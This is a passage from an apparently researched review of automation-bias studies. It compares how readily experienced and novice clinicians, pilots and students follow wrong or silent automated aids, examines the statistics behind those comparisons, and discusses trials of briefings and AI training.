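| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 0.63 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 0.22 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 0 |

All three groups did equally well on these places when they worked alone, so the difference between them when they used the aid is hard to attribute to skill at the task. The residents' deference rate is close to the estimate for the inexperienced mammogram readers, but the specialists' rate of zero is far below the veterans' 0.37. One possible reason is that a vascular loop has a recognisable shape that a neuroradiologist has seen many times, whereas the boundary between two BI-RADS categories is a matter of judgement, which gives a veteran less to check a suggestion against.

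Three readers per group is a very small basis for these contrasts, and three other specialists might have shifted their ratings. A move from 1 to 2 on the scale is also only a loss of certainty, since 2 still means "likely not present". The harder outcomes shifted less. The residents' specificity (the share of aneurysm-free patients they correctly cleared) fell from 81% to 66%, which could be chance (p = 0.20). However, they recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false marks, up from 9, while the specialists' recommendations hardly changed.

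The residents also benefited most from the program. They missed 31% of the real aneurysms without it and none with it, while the specialists missed very few either way. All three groups read faster with the program. The specialists' reading time fell by 23%, close to the residents' 28%, but the specialists did not become more easily misled. Faster reading is therefore not a reliable sign of careless checking.

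Some of the apparent deference to the program may have been self-protection. Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged, for medico-legal reasons, to follow up anything the program marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Such a doctor can correctly doubt a false mark and still order a follow-up scan. More experience in reading scans would not remove that motive, although senior doctors may feel safer resisting it.

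AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes a study with a similar design by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, and finally with AI that also displayed heatmaps of the areas behind its recommendation. The team secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible.

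When the radiologists saw the wrong recommendation before deciding, the least experienced pair followed it in 25 of 60 cases (41.7%) and the most experienced pair in 18 of 60 (30.0%). The risk ratio is 0.72, close to the 0.68 among Dratsch's radiologists, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 1.17, even without accounting for the fact that only two people produced each figure. Deciding alone before seeing the recommendation gave neither pair much protection, and the gap between them was much the same (38.3% against 28.3%).

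The heatmaps made more difference than seniority. With them, the least experienced pair followed 20.0% of the wrong recommendations, a lower rate than the senior pair's without them. But the heatmap session always came last, after the readers had gone through the same mammograms twice, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the cases or the aid.

### Experienced readers and a silent aid

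These experiments tested commission errors. The most detailed evidence on omission errors comes from *Automation bias in action* (2026), in which Taib, Partridge and colleagues recorded the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme. The readers had a median of 14 years of experience, and the middle half had 7 to 25 years. They read 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI program that marked suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the program had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had marked.

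For the 14 cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it. Because the readers' unaided accuracy is known here, the formula gives a deference rate of about 0.45, but this is a rough estimate based on medians. The readers also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases with the program, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, which fits the idea that people search less when an aid marks nothing.

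On the healthy cases that the program had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39% when readers used the program, the opposite of what automation bias predicts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the program had marked three areas. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it when working alone, but only two did so with the program.

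One explanation is that these readers were skilled enough to dismiss false marks but could not make up for a missing one. Another is that they were more reluctant to recall patients in the second session, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity together. Every reader did the unaided session first, so the design cannot fully separate the program's effect from that of session order. The eye-tracking results are some evidence against a general change in behaviour, because *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) found that the readers' gaze changed only when the program was wrong.

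Neither the team's abstract nor the news reports compare the more and less experienced readers, and with ten people any such comparison would be weak. The experiment does show errors by readers who, Hall notes, had much practice in mammography but little with AI. Despite many years of reading mammograms, they missed cancers that they had been able to find six weeks earlier. The result does not show whether trainees would have missed more.

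### When skill explains the gap

Larger studies have had to recruit across specialties. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) sent eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a diagnosis written by human experts, and two of the eight diagnoses were wrong. Some participants were told that the diagnoses came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist. The label did not significantly affect participants' accuracy.

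The team reported that 27.5% of radiologists and 41.7% of the other doctors accepted both wrong diagnoses, while 28.3% and 17.3%, respectively, rejected both. The rest must have accepted exactly one, which implies that radiologists accepted 137 of 276 wrong diagnoses (50%) and the other doctors 158 of 254 (62%). The risk ratio is 0.80. The gap is 13 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 21 points after allowing for the two answers from each doctor.

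These counts also undercut the case for a distinct group of gullible doctors. Gaube and colleagues call physicians who accepted all the wrong advice "susceptible", but each doctor had only two opportunities, so most of the apparent difference between susceptible and critical doctors could be luck. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, about 25% would have accepted both, and 27.5% did. For the other doctors, a similar calculation gives 39%, and the observed figure was 42%.

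Radiologists were 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the less specialised doctors were 38 points more accurate. By the subtraction used for the mammogram study, those differences are the deference rates, about 0.40 and 0.38. The groups' accuracy when they did not defer was about 0.84 and 0.61. In this experiment, radiologists deferred about as often as the less specialised doctors, and made fewer errors only because they were better at judging X-rays themselves.

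This result differs from those of the mammogram and aneurysm studies, in which the veterans also deferred less. The radiologists in Gaube's study were mostly young, with 68% aged 25 to 34 and an average of seven years in practice, so they may resemble Dratsch's middle group more than his veterans. They rated the advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from AI, but they followed it just as often. A professional's stated scepticism about an aid is therefore weak evidence that they check it.

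A similar later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), included 106 radiologists and 117 other physicians. The researchers had planned for 128 of each and warn that they may have missed small differences between the two groups.

### Adjusting for diagnostic skill

Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, tried to separate skill from other aspects of expertise by measuring it first. Their 210 participants, 133 nurses and 77 physicians working in Germany, judged from photographs whether the skin at the edge of a chronic wound was macerated (softened by moisture). They judged six images alone and then six with AI recommendations, three of which were wrong. The team did not tell participants that some recommendations could be wrong.

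People with certified training in wound care agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, and people without it with 46%, a risk ratio of 0.64. An answer of "not sure" counted as half an agreement. After a regression adjusted for each person's score on the first six images, their profession, gender and age, and how useful they thought the system was, the trained group's advantage shrank from 17 to 12.5 points (95% interval 5.5 to 19.6). Other things equal, a more skilled person who had judged five of the first six images correctly would agree with wrong advice about 8 points less often than someone who had judged three correctly.

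Physicians agreed with 37.5% of the wrong recommendations and nurses with 39.4%, but after adjustment physicians agreed 9 percentage points less often. The unadjusted rates, which made medical training look irrelevant, were probably close because more of the nurses had wound-care certificates, which offset the physicians' advantage.

Even so, the 12.5 points do not show that training made people check the aid more. The adjustment for skill relies on only six images, and a person who would judge 70% of such images correctly could easily score anywhere from three to six. It therefore removes only part of the difference in skill and leaves the rest attributed to the certificate. Staff also choose to take such courses, and those who do may be more interested in wounds or more careful in general.

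Another problem with the outcome is that the question had only two possible answers, so agreeing with a wrong recommendation was the same as making a mistake. Participants did so in about 39% of cases on average, but so would people who were 61% accurate and never looked at the advice. The team did not publish the average score on the first six images, so some or even all of the 39% could be ordinary diagnostic error. The certificate holders' lower rate is good evidence that they used the aid more safely, but weaker evidence that they were less influenced by it.

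### Doctors who answered before seeing the advice

Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), avoided that problem by recording each doctor's answer twice. She later published the experiment with colleagues. Twenty-six British general practitioners prescribed for 20 written cases, saw advice from a simulated computer aid, and could then change their prescriptions. The advice was right in 14 cases. Goddard counted a switch from a right prescription to a wrong one as an error due to the aid.

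Goddard reports 27 such switches, which is 5.2% of all 520 decisions and 17.3% of the 156 decisions with wrong advice. Both denominators include cases where the doctor's first answer was already wrong, so no such switch was possible. If the doctors started out right on about half of the wrong-advice cases, as they did overall, they had about 79 chances to switch from a right answer to a wrong one and did so about 34% of the time. That is close to Pesapane's 33.9% for radiologists who also decided before seeing wrong advice, though the aids and tasks have little in common.

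The doctors had between 2 and 40 years of clinical experience. Those with more experience changed their prescriptions less often (a correlation of −0.61, which is unlikely to be chance). They were not significantly more accurate before the advice, so knowing the right answer more often does little to explain why they switched less. They also did not report more confidence in their prescriptions.

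The less experienced half also made more switches from right to wrong, but the difference was not significant. Goddard's p-value of 0.07 appears to come from a one-sided test, since her test statistic of 1.49 gives about 0.14 in the usual two-sided test. With 27 errors from 15 doctors, the experiment could not show that experience protects against these errors or rule out a large protective effect. It also found no sign that frequent users of decision aids made more or fewer such errors than people who rarely used them. This is one of the few direct tests of experience with aids, as distinct from task expertise.

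The doctors in this experiment would have done better by accepting every recommendation. They were right 50% of the time alone and 58% after seeing the advice, which was right 70% of the time. The experienced doctors' caution protected them from some bad advice but also led them to reject much good advice. In the aneurysm study, by contrast, the specialists had little need of the aid because they were already accurate.

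### Stronger readers can lose more

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reported a result that points the other way when they reanalysed an earlier mammography trial of a program that marked suspicious areas for radiologists. The prompts helped the weaker readers slightly with the easier cancers but made the strongest readers worse at finding the difficult ones. Those programs are long out of date, so their miss rates can't be used to judge current software, but how readers responded to the prompts is still relevant.

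The strongest readers can lose the most accuracy when an aid fails, even if they trust it no more than other readers do. A reader who defers to the aid in a fraction *d* of cases, and would otherwise have been right in a fraction *a* of them, loses *da* in accuracy. Suppose two readers each defer in 20% of cases when the program fails to flag a cancer. One who would have found 90% of the difficult cancers alone loses 18 percentage points and finds 72%, while one who would have found 30% loses 6 points and finds 24%. A hospital that looked only at these drops would conclude that the stronger reader was more biased, although both deferred equally often.

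The drop in performance and the final error rate can therefore rank people in opposite orders, so whether a study finds that expertise helps may depend on which one the researchers report. In the eye-tracking study, the veterans' 32-point fall in sensitivity looks alarming partly because they had found 71% of those cancers unaided, whereas a trainee who found 30% unaided could not have lost 32 points.

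Tschandl and colleagues (2020), in an experiment on recognising skin cancer, found that the least experienced clinicians gained most from good AI support and that faulty support misled clinicians at every level, including experts. Both findings follow from how accurate clinicians are without advice, since less accurate clinicians have more errors that right advice can correct and more accurate clinicians have more correct answers that wrong advice can change. Gaube and colleagues nonetheless cite that experiment when they suggest that inexperienced physicians may be more susceptible to inaccurate advice. Both descriptions can be true if "susceptible" refers to how readily clinicians follow advice and "misled" refers to how much accuracy they lose.

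### Language models

Most of this evidence concerns programs that mark an image or name a category. A language model writes a fluent argument, which could persuade readers who would not be persuaded by a category alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it reviewed had not tested directly. Fluent explanations might also narrow the gap between juniors and seniors by giving juniors a rationale to check, or widen it because only seniors can tell when a well-written rationale is wrong.

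*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which residents in breast imaging received risk estimates from a language model, some of them wrong. The wrong estimates did not significantly reduce the residents' accuracy on the BI-RADS scale. But in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, the residents changed their plan for the patient to follow the wrong estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations.

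The residents had evidently read the image properly and then followed the estimate instead of their own reading. Only one of 11 commission errors in the AutoCAMS experiments was of this kind. A test that scored only the BI-RADS category, as Dratsch's did, would have missed most of the effect. All the participants were trainees, so the simulation cannot show whether senior radiologists would have kept to their own plans. Senior radiologists make such decisions more often and carry more of the responsibility for them. This could make them firmer, or more anxious about contradicting a written risk estimate that a court might later read.

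## What reviews conclude about expertise and why estimates differ

In the main reviews, researchers agree that experienced people make automation-bias errors, and most think they make fewer than novices. None of the reviews gives a pooled estimate of how many fewer.

### Four verdicts

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that both naive and expert participants show automation bias. Goddard describes their article as a broad overview that includes theoretical and anecdotal papers, so the conclusion does not rest on a fixed number of studies. Their conclusion about experts is also only that the bias exists, which would be true even if experts erred a tenth as often as novices.

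*Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) included 74 of 13,821 papers and lists task-specific experience among the factors that influence the bias. The longer account in Goddard's thesis cites only eight papers on experience. In several of them, people inexperienced at the task made more errors because of the aid, although inexperienced users also gained the most from it overall. In another, experience with a particular system was associated with worse monitoring.

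Later writers have drawn different conclusions from this review. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety trade magazine PSQH, calls the evidence on experience conflicting. *Can Less Be More?*, by de Vries, Franke and Schrills, cites the same review for the claim that novices are more strongly affected.

Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review covered 40 studies, six of them in health care, and focused mainly on how hard it is to check an aid's output. They found that people over-rely on aids even when they have only one task, typically when checking is laborious. The review helps explain when expertise might matter but does not estimate how much.

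The most favourable verdict is also the most recent. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total and called professional experience the most critical protective factor. When they list the factors that reduce the bias, however, they cite only five studies for experience and expertise:

- Kim's aneurysm study had nine readers.
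- Kücking's wound study measured certified training, which staff had chosen to take.
- A study of 92 radiologists tested heatmaps and positive or negative information about AI, and Romeo and Conti themselves report no significant differences between its groups.
- Another experiment gave extra knowledge of lending to some of its 40 students, so it compared better and worse informed novices.
- Only the fifth, with 116 participants, is described as a direct comparison of novices and experts in which the novices were more biased.

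That is reasonable support for the direction of the effect, but too little to rank expertise above every other influence.

### Why nobody has pooled the results

Goddard pooled four studies that compared clinicians who received wrong computer advice with clinicians who worked without it. Those with the advice made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), and those without it in 172 of 407 (42%). The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% interval 1.11 to 1.44). This measures how much wrong advice increases clinicians' errors in general, but doesn't show whether it affects experienced clinicians less.

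Goddard could combine these four studies because they had similar designs, with written advice, a control group and a count of wrong decisions. Pooling an expertise effect would require every study to report the number of errors and wrong-advice cases for each of two groups, and to define those groups similarly. She found that researchers rarely reported even how reliable the aid was. Many had set out to study something else and recorded automation-bias errors only incidentally.

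The newer studies are no easier to combine. Romeo and Conti's 35 studies include tasks as different as reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), choosing job candidates and classifying aircraft. Some researchers counted agreement with wrong advice, some counted complete changes of answer, and some used the "weight of advice", which measures how far a person moves an estimate towards the advice. An average of these results would have no clear meaning and would hide any real variation between tasks in how much expertise helps.

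### The choice of measure

Two researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same answers. Suppose a group of novices and a group of experts each judge 100 cases, writing down an answer to each before seeing advice that is always wrong. The novices start out right in 40 cases and abandon the right answer in 16 of them. The experts start out right in 80 and abandon it in 24. Nobody corrects a wrong answer.

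| Measure | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Switches from right to wrong, per 100 cases | 16 | 24 |
| Switches as a share of right first answers | 40% | 30% |
| Wrong final answers, per 100 cases | 76 | 44 |

The experts look more biased by the first measure, somewhat less biased by the second and much safer by the third. The first measure is common. In four studies that Goddard reviewed, 6% to 11% of cases ended in a switch from a right answer to a wrong one, but the denominator included cases in which the first answer was already wrong.

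Differences between experts and novices are also harder to detect when error rates are near 0% or 100%. If expertise always halved the odds of following wrong advice, then advice that half of novices followed would be followed by a third of experts, a gap of 17 points. If the advice were so persuasive that 95% of novices followed it, about 90% of experts would too. If it were so absurd that only 4% of novices followed it, about 2% of experts would. Expertise has the same effect on the odds in all three cases, but a study would have much chance of detecting it only in the first. The false fire warning that every pilot in Mosier's experiment obeyed is an extreme example.

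### What years of service stand for

Some of the conflict among Goddard's eight papers arises because she grouped skill at the task and familiarity with the aid together as "experience". One study linked experience with the system to worse monitoring, which she attributes to habituation, a weaker response to something seen many times.

More experienced workers also tend to be older, and age may affect how much they rely on automation. Goddard reports that in an experiment by Ho and colleagues (2005), older users of a medication-management system trusted it more, had less confidence in their own performance and made more errors through over-reliance. If age has a similar effect among professionals, it would offset part of the benefit of skill in any comparison of 60-year-old and 30-year-old doctors.

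Confidence also complicates comparisons by experience. Dreiseitl and Binder (2005) had physicians make a diagnosis before seeing a decision aid's output. When the aid disagreed, the physicians changed their diagnosis 24% of the time. More experienced physicians changed slightly less often, as did those who were confident in their first diagnosis. Experienced people tend to be more confident, so a comparison by years of practice can't show whether they resisted the aid because they judged the evidence better or because they were surer of themselves.

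Case mix affects estimates based on records of real work. If a hospital sends its hardest scans to its senior radiologists, they may follow more wrong advice than their juniors even though they would do better on any given scan.

### Wrong advice that experts can check

How much expertise helps probably depends on whether evidence against the advice is available to the user. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that how a person uses an aid depends on the details of each case, the person's skills, the aid's design and how these interact. If so, expertise has no single effect for studies to estimate.

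Airport baggage screening could illustrate such an interaction. In an experiment that de Vries and colleagues cite, experienced screeners appeared to form their own view of an X-ray image and use the aid to confirm it, while novices based their decisions on the aid's output. Experienced screeners can do this because the evidence is in the image. If the aid marks a hairdryer as a weapon, they can see the mistake at once.

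Now suppose a prescribing program recommends a dose based on an outdated kidney test, and the new result is in another system. A senior doctor will know better than a junior one what to do with the new result, but nothing on the screen shows either of them that it exists, so skill helps only if the doctor looks for it. This distinction fits the contrast between Kim's neuroradiologists and Dratsch's veterans. It is also close to what Lyell and Coiera mean by verification complexity, although they did not test whether it changes the gap between experts and novices.

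### Groups of ten

A study with a good measure and a clear definition of expertise may still be too small to show whether expertise reduces errors. Suppose ten experts and ten novices each receive one piece of wrong advice, and three experts and six novices follow it. The experts err half as often, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 60 percentage points in the experts' favour to 12 in the novices' favour, and the interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.17 to 1.46.

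Giving each person more cases makes the estimate more precise only up to a point, because errors cluster in particular people. The table shows the margin of error for the difference between two groups of ten people when error rates are near 50%. The middle column assumes a correlation of 0.25 between answers from the same person, which roughly reproduces the clustering in Skitka's flight experiment.

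| Wrong-advice cases per person | Margin with clustered errors | Margin with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±44 points | ±44 points |
| 3 | ±31 points | ±25 points |
| 12 | ±24 points | ±13 points |
| Unlimited | ±22 points | 0 |

Dratsch's radiologists were close to the last column. Their errors clustered little, so with 12 wrong suggestions per radiologist, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of 11 was about 11 points. Researchers cannot count on such low clustering in advance. With clustering like Skitka's, two groups of ten with 12 cases per person would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 35 points, which is larger than most of the gaps in the clinical studies.

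Small studies can also produce inflated estimates. If the true gap is 13 points and the margin of error is 24, a result is statistically significant only when the observed gap is nearly twice the true one. A reviewer who collects only the significant results from small studies will overestimate how much expertise helps, while one who counts the non-significant results as evidence of no difference will underestimate it.

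De Vries and colleagues had 11 physicians and 10 medical students assess forearm fractures in children using two versions of a simulated aid. One version recommended a diagnosis and treatment, and the other gave feedback on the user's own ideas. When the aid's output was deliberately wrong, the students seemed to do worse with the feedback version, but the physicians did not.

The difference between the groups was 0.57 standard deviations (p = 0.21), usually considered a medium-sized effect. The 95% interval is roughly −0.3 to 1.4, so the result is compatible with a very large difference or a small one in the opposite direction. The team reports that the study was underpowered and that none of its hypotheses were supported. But it writes in the abstract that the results "suggest that only novices tend to over-rely" on the less automated version, so a reviewer who read only the abstract could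 count the study as evidence that expertise reduces over-reliance.

### The case for a modest advantage and the case for a large one

Studies that compare neighbouring levels of seniority give the strongest support for the view that experts are only modestly less susceptible to automation bias. In Gaube's study, radiologists given wrong advice made only a fifth fewer errors than less specialised doctors, and they deferred to the advice about as often.

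In an experiment that Romeo and Conti summarise, Bond and colleagues (2018) asked 15 cardiology fellows and 15 other physicians to interpret ECGs. Wrong automated diagnoses cut the fellows' accuracy from 85% to 42% and the others' from 86% to 27%. The fellows therefore erred in 58% of these cases and the others in 73%, a risk ratio of 0.80. If physicians with specialist training still err more than half the time when the aid is wrong, an organisation cannot rely on their expertise to catch the aid's mistakes.

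This case is weaker as an estimate of what a whole career does, because fellows are still in specialist training and Gaube's radiologists averaged only seven years in practice. Bond's two groups had similar starting accuracy, which also suggests that the fellows deferred less. If 85% and 86% are the doctors' accuracy without advice, the deference formula gives rates of about 0.51 for the fellows and 0.68 for the other group. If they are the accuracy with correct advice, the rates are 0.43 and 0.59. With 15 people in each group, either gap could still be partly chance.

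The evidence that expertise gives a substantial advantage depends on comparisons with the most experienced people, such as Dratsch's veterans and Kim's neuroradiologists. These comparisons cover a wider range of experience than Gaube's or Bond's, which a study needs to detect the benefit if it comes mostly late in a career.

But there were only five veterans and three neuroradiologists. Both studies also used images, where the evidence against the advice was in plain view.

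Romeo and Conti class some of the errors in Dratsch's study as omissions and note that the groups made similar numbers of these, so experience reduced only the commission errors. For aids that fail by not giving an alert, the best direct comparison is still Singh's 1998 experiment, in which pilots with a few hundred flying hours caught more failures than non-pilots.

The two cases are closer than they sound when put on the same scale. In the clinical studies by Bond, Dratsch, Gaube, Kücking and Pesapane, the more expert group made 20% to 36% fewer errors when the advice was wrong (risk ratios of 0.80 to 0.64). Whether that seems modest or substantial depends on whether one expected experts to be nearly immune or no better than others. The range is not a pooled estimate, because the five teams compared different groups on different tasks. Two of the risk ratios also come from groups of 15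 or fewer, and their confidence intervals may well include 1. Larger benefits, like the one among Kim's neuroradiologists, are plausible for specialists doing the exact task they specialise in.

### Confidence and knowledge of AI

Reliance on an aid depends on more than job skill. In a study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues (2025), which Romeo and Conti also review, more medical experience was associated with greater self-reliance, but trust explained up to 24% of the variation in how much the doctors relied on the aid. That variation covers appropriate reliance as well as errors. Two equally skilled dermatologists could therefore respond differently to the same wrong advice.

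Confidence seems to protect people only when they have the skill to justify it. Bond's team found that confidence predicted accuracy among cardiology fellows, while less experienced physicians remained vulnerable even when they were confident. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, guidance for health staff on clinical reasoning and decision-making, warns that under-confident non-specialists may accept AI recommendations uncritically, while experienced clinicians may dismiss them whether or not they are right. Such clinicians would do well in a test that counted only wrong advice, even though they had ignored the advice rather than checked it.

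In the largest study of knowledge about AI, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-classification task set in a national-security context and measured how often they changed their decisions after an AI made a recommendation. According to Romeo and Conti's summary, people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge relied on it about as much as they should.

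Over-reliance that rises with a little knowledge of AI and falls with more could produce contradictory findings in smaller studies. A researcher who compared people with no knowledge and people with a little would conclude that knowledge increases over-reliance, while one who compared people with a little and people with a lot would conclude that knowledge reduces it. People with more job skill may also know less about AI. If junior doctors know less medicine than their seniors but more about AI, a comparison by seniority combines two effects that could partly cancel out.

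Romeo and Conti attribute the middle of the curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with superficial knowledge overestimate how much they know. This is plausible, but switching rates alone do not establish it. The rates also measure reliance rather than errors, because switching to the AI's answer is an improvement when the AI is right. The participants were members of the public, whose judgements about unfamiliar aircraft may be a poor guide to how an air-defence officer would treat the same advice.

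Horowitz and Kahn also did not randomly assign people to know more or less about AI. Those with moderate knowledge may have differed from the others in, for example, their enthusiasm for technology, and might have relied on the AI just as much without that knowledge. This matters for anyone planning a short course on AI for staff who know almost nothing about it. The course could take them from avoiding the aid to trusting it too much if learning itself moves people along the curve, but it might not if the curve only reflects differences between kinds of people. Only a trial that randomly assigns the training can distinguish these possibilities.

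## Trials of briefings, practice and AI courses

Employers who want fewer automation-bias errors can start by telling staff that these errors exist. A briefing takes minutes and needs no simulator. In 2000, Skitka told Aviation Today that pointing out the potential errors in training was the most immediate step to take. Longer practice and AI courses take more resources, with the similar hope that people who understand the problem or know the task better will check the aid more. The main difference from failure-exposure training is that none of these methods requires trainees to see the aid fail.

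### Three versions of the instructions

Skitka's crew experiment with 144 students also tested three sets of instructions. The experimenters told one group only that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and told another that they must check every directive. The third group got a full briefing, in which the experimenters explained that people tend to rely too much on decision aids, described omission and commission errors, and said how to prevent them by watching the instruments even when the aid is silent and verifying every directive.

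Each group contained 16 students flying alone and 16 pairs, so there were 32 scores per group. The intervals in the table are calculated from the averages and standard deviations in Skitka's report.

| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of six | Difference from the ordinary instructions, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "You can verify" (ordinary) | 3.84 (64%) | |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 (55%) | −9 points (−25 to +7) |
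| Full briefing on automation bias | 2.59 (43%) | −21 points (−35 to −7) |

The briefing cut commission errors by about a third (risk ratio 0.67, interval roughly 0.51 to 0.89), a useful effect for a few minutes of talk. But the briefed students still followed 43% of the wrong directives, even though the gauge or map that contradicted each one was on the same screen and they had just heard why they should check it.

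Skitka concluded that the briefing worked and the order to verify did not. Her data support the first conclusion better than the second. She reports a test statistic (F) of 12.80 for the differences among the three groups, but the published averages and standard deviations give about 3.8. The larger number is close to an intermediate quantity in the same calculation, so it may be an error. A value of 3.8 is still statistically significant, and so is the gap between the briefing and the ordinary instructions. The 12-point gap between the briefing and the order to verify is not statistically significant, since its confidence interval runs from about 4 points in favor of the order to 28 points in favor of the briefing.

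The order to verify may therefore have helped too. With 32 scores per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 21 points. It would have needed about 190 per group to have the same chance of detecting the 9-point drop that the order seems to have produced. The briefing also included the order to verify, so Skitka's design can't separate the effect of explaining automation bias from the effect of the order.

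### Why the briefing did not reduce omission errors

In all, 51% of the students missed at least one unannounced event. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt (2000) reported in *Automation bias and errors* that the briefing did not reduce these errors.

This null result is also weak. Scores varied so widely that a briefing that cut omission errors by a third, from 31% to about 21%, would have had only a little over a one-in-four chance of reaching statistical significance. The experiment makes it unlikely that the briefing nearly eliminated omission errors, but a reduction proportionally as large as the one in commission errors could easily have gone undetected.

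There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect, though. A wrong directive appears on the screen, where the student can check it, but a missed event gives no such cue, so the student has to keep scanning four gauges and a map for the whole flight while steering with a joystick. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, finds that complacency occurs in this kind of situation, where manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Telling people to scan more doesn't increase the attention they have available.

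The on-screen prompt, which added the word "Verify" to every directive for half of the students, did not significantly reduce commission errors either. It could hardly have reduced omission errors, because those occur when the aid gives no directive, and then no prompt appeared.

In her earlier experiment with 80 students, Skitka analysed answers from 39 who had the aid. Those who felt they could leave responsibility for the gauges and map to the aid made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and commission errors (0.66). If that feeling causes the errors, a briefing that makes students responsible again could reduce them. But she asked about it after the flights, so students who had relied heavily on the aid may simply have been describing what they had done.

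### The same idea with professional crews

In a parallel experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center, Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell (2001) gave similar instructions to 48 professional glass-cockpit pilots, who flew simulated flights with automation failures in crews of two. The training ranged from a reminder to verify the automation to a full briefing on automation-bias errors, and some crews saw prompts on their displays. Neither the training nor the prompts reduced errors. The best predictors of a crew's performance were its performance on an earlier control leg and the importance of the event. As in the earlier pilot study, some crew members remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared.

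Authors often cite this experiment as evidence that briefings don't help experts, but its 48 pilots formed only 24 crews. Suppose half of the crews had the full briefing, each crew had six chances to err, and errors clustered in particular crews about as much as they did among Skitka's students. The experiment would then have had roughly a 40% chance of detecting a 21-point improvement, the size of the effect on students. If the team instead split the crews evenly among three kinds of instruction, the chance falls below 30%. Even if the briefing helped pilots as much as it helped students, the experiment would more likely than not have failed to detect the improvement.

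Pilots might still gain less from a briefing than undergraduates do. Airline pilots have been told for years to cross-check their instruments, so they learn little from a reminder, whereas the students had first seen the aid only minutes earlier. An experiment could test this by asking crews beforehand what they knew about automation errors, but it would need several times as many crews.

The control leg matters in practice because crews may differ from one another more than any briefing changes them. If they do, an airline may gain more by watching how each crew normally checks its automation than by giving every crew the same lecture. Twenty-four crews are too few to settle this, but airlines can easily observe a crew's usual habits in routine simulator sessions.

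### More practice without failures

Practice might help even when advice does not, because a person who has learned a task thoroughly has attention to spare for checking. To test this, Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman (2001) had participants practise a flight-simulation task for up to 60 minutes before working with automation. Longer practice did not reduce complacency.

An hour is short compared with a pilot's or doctor's training, so the experiment is weak evidence about professional skill. It fits the deference formula, in which practice at the task raises a person's own accuracy (*a*) but does not change the deference rate (*d*). If a trainee defers in 40% of cases, raising *a* from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers the error rate under wrong advice only from 52% to 43%. Practice with an aid that always works could increase *d* if the success loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model operates during training.

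Metzger and colleagues (2000) tested variable-priority training, in which trainees practise several tasks at once and are asked to favour one and then another, so that they learn to divide their attention deliberately. Participants with this training were less complacent, but the difference was only a trend. The approach is better suited to reducing omission errors than a briefing is, because it directly addresses the competition between tasks. A larger trial would be needed to show how much it helps.

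### What the 2010 verdict rests on

Parasuraman and Manzey write that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice", based mainly on Singh's experiment. They also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, based mainly on the two experiments by Skitka and Mosier.

Those two experiments disagree on commission errors. Skitka's students improved and Mosier's crews didn't, but there were too few crews to show whether this difference was real. The results agree on omission errors, but both experiments could easily have missed a moderate benefit. On a fair reading, a short briefing leaves many errors in place, and nobody has measured its average effect precisely. This falls far short of showing that training can't work, particularly since "training" in these experiments meant a few minutes of spoken instruction shortly before the test flight.

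The verdict has lasted partly because it is so short. Neither experiment tried practice in which the aid gives wrong advice and the trainee discovers it, but readers who see the verdict in an abstract can easily take "training" to include every kind, including this one.

### Doctors who had taken an AI course

AI courses are much longer than Skitka's briefing. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025, all 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate a model's output critically. The trial's registry entry, FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, set a minimum of ten hours and required hands-on practice. Practice with a real language model may have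 shown the doctors some mistakes by chance, so the course probably went beyond instruction.

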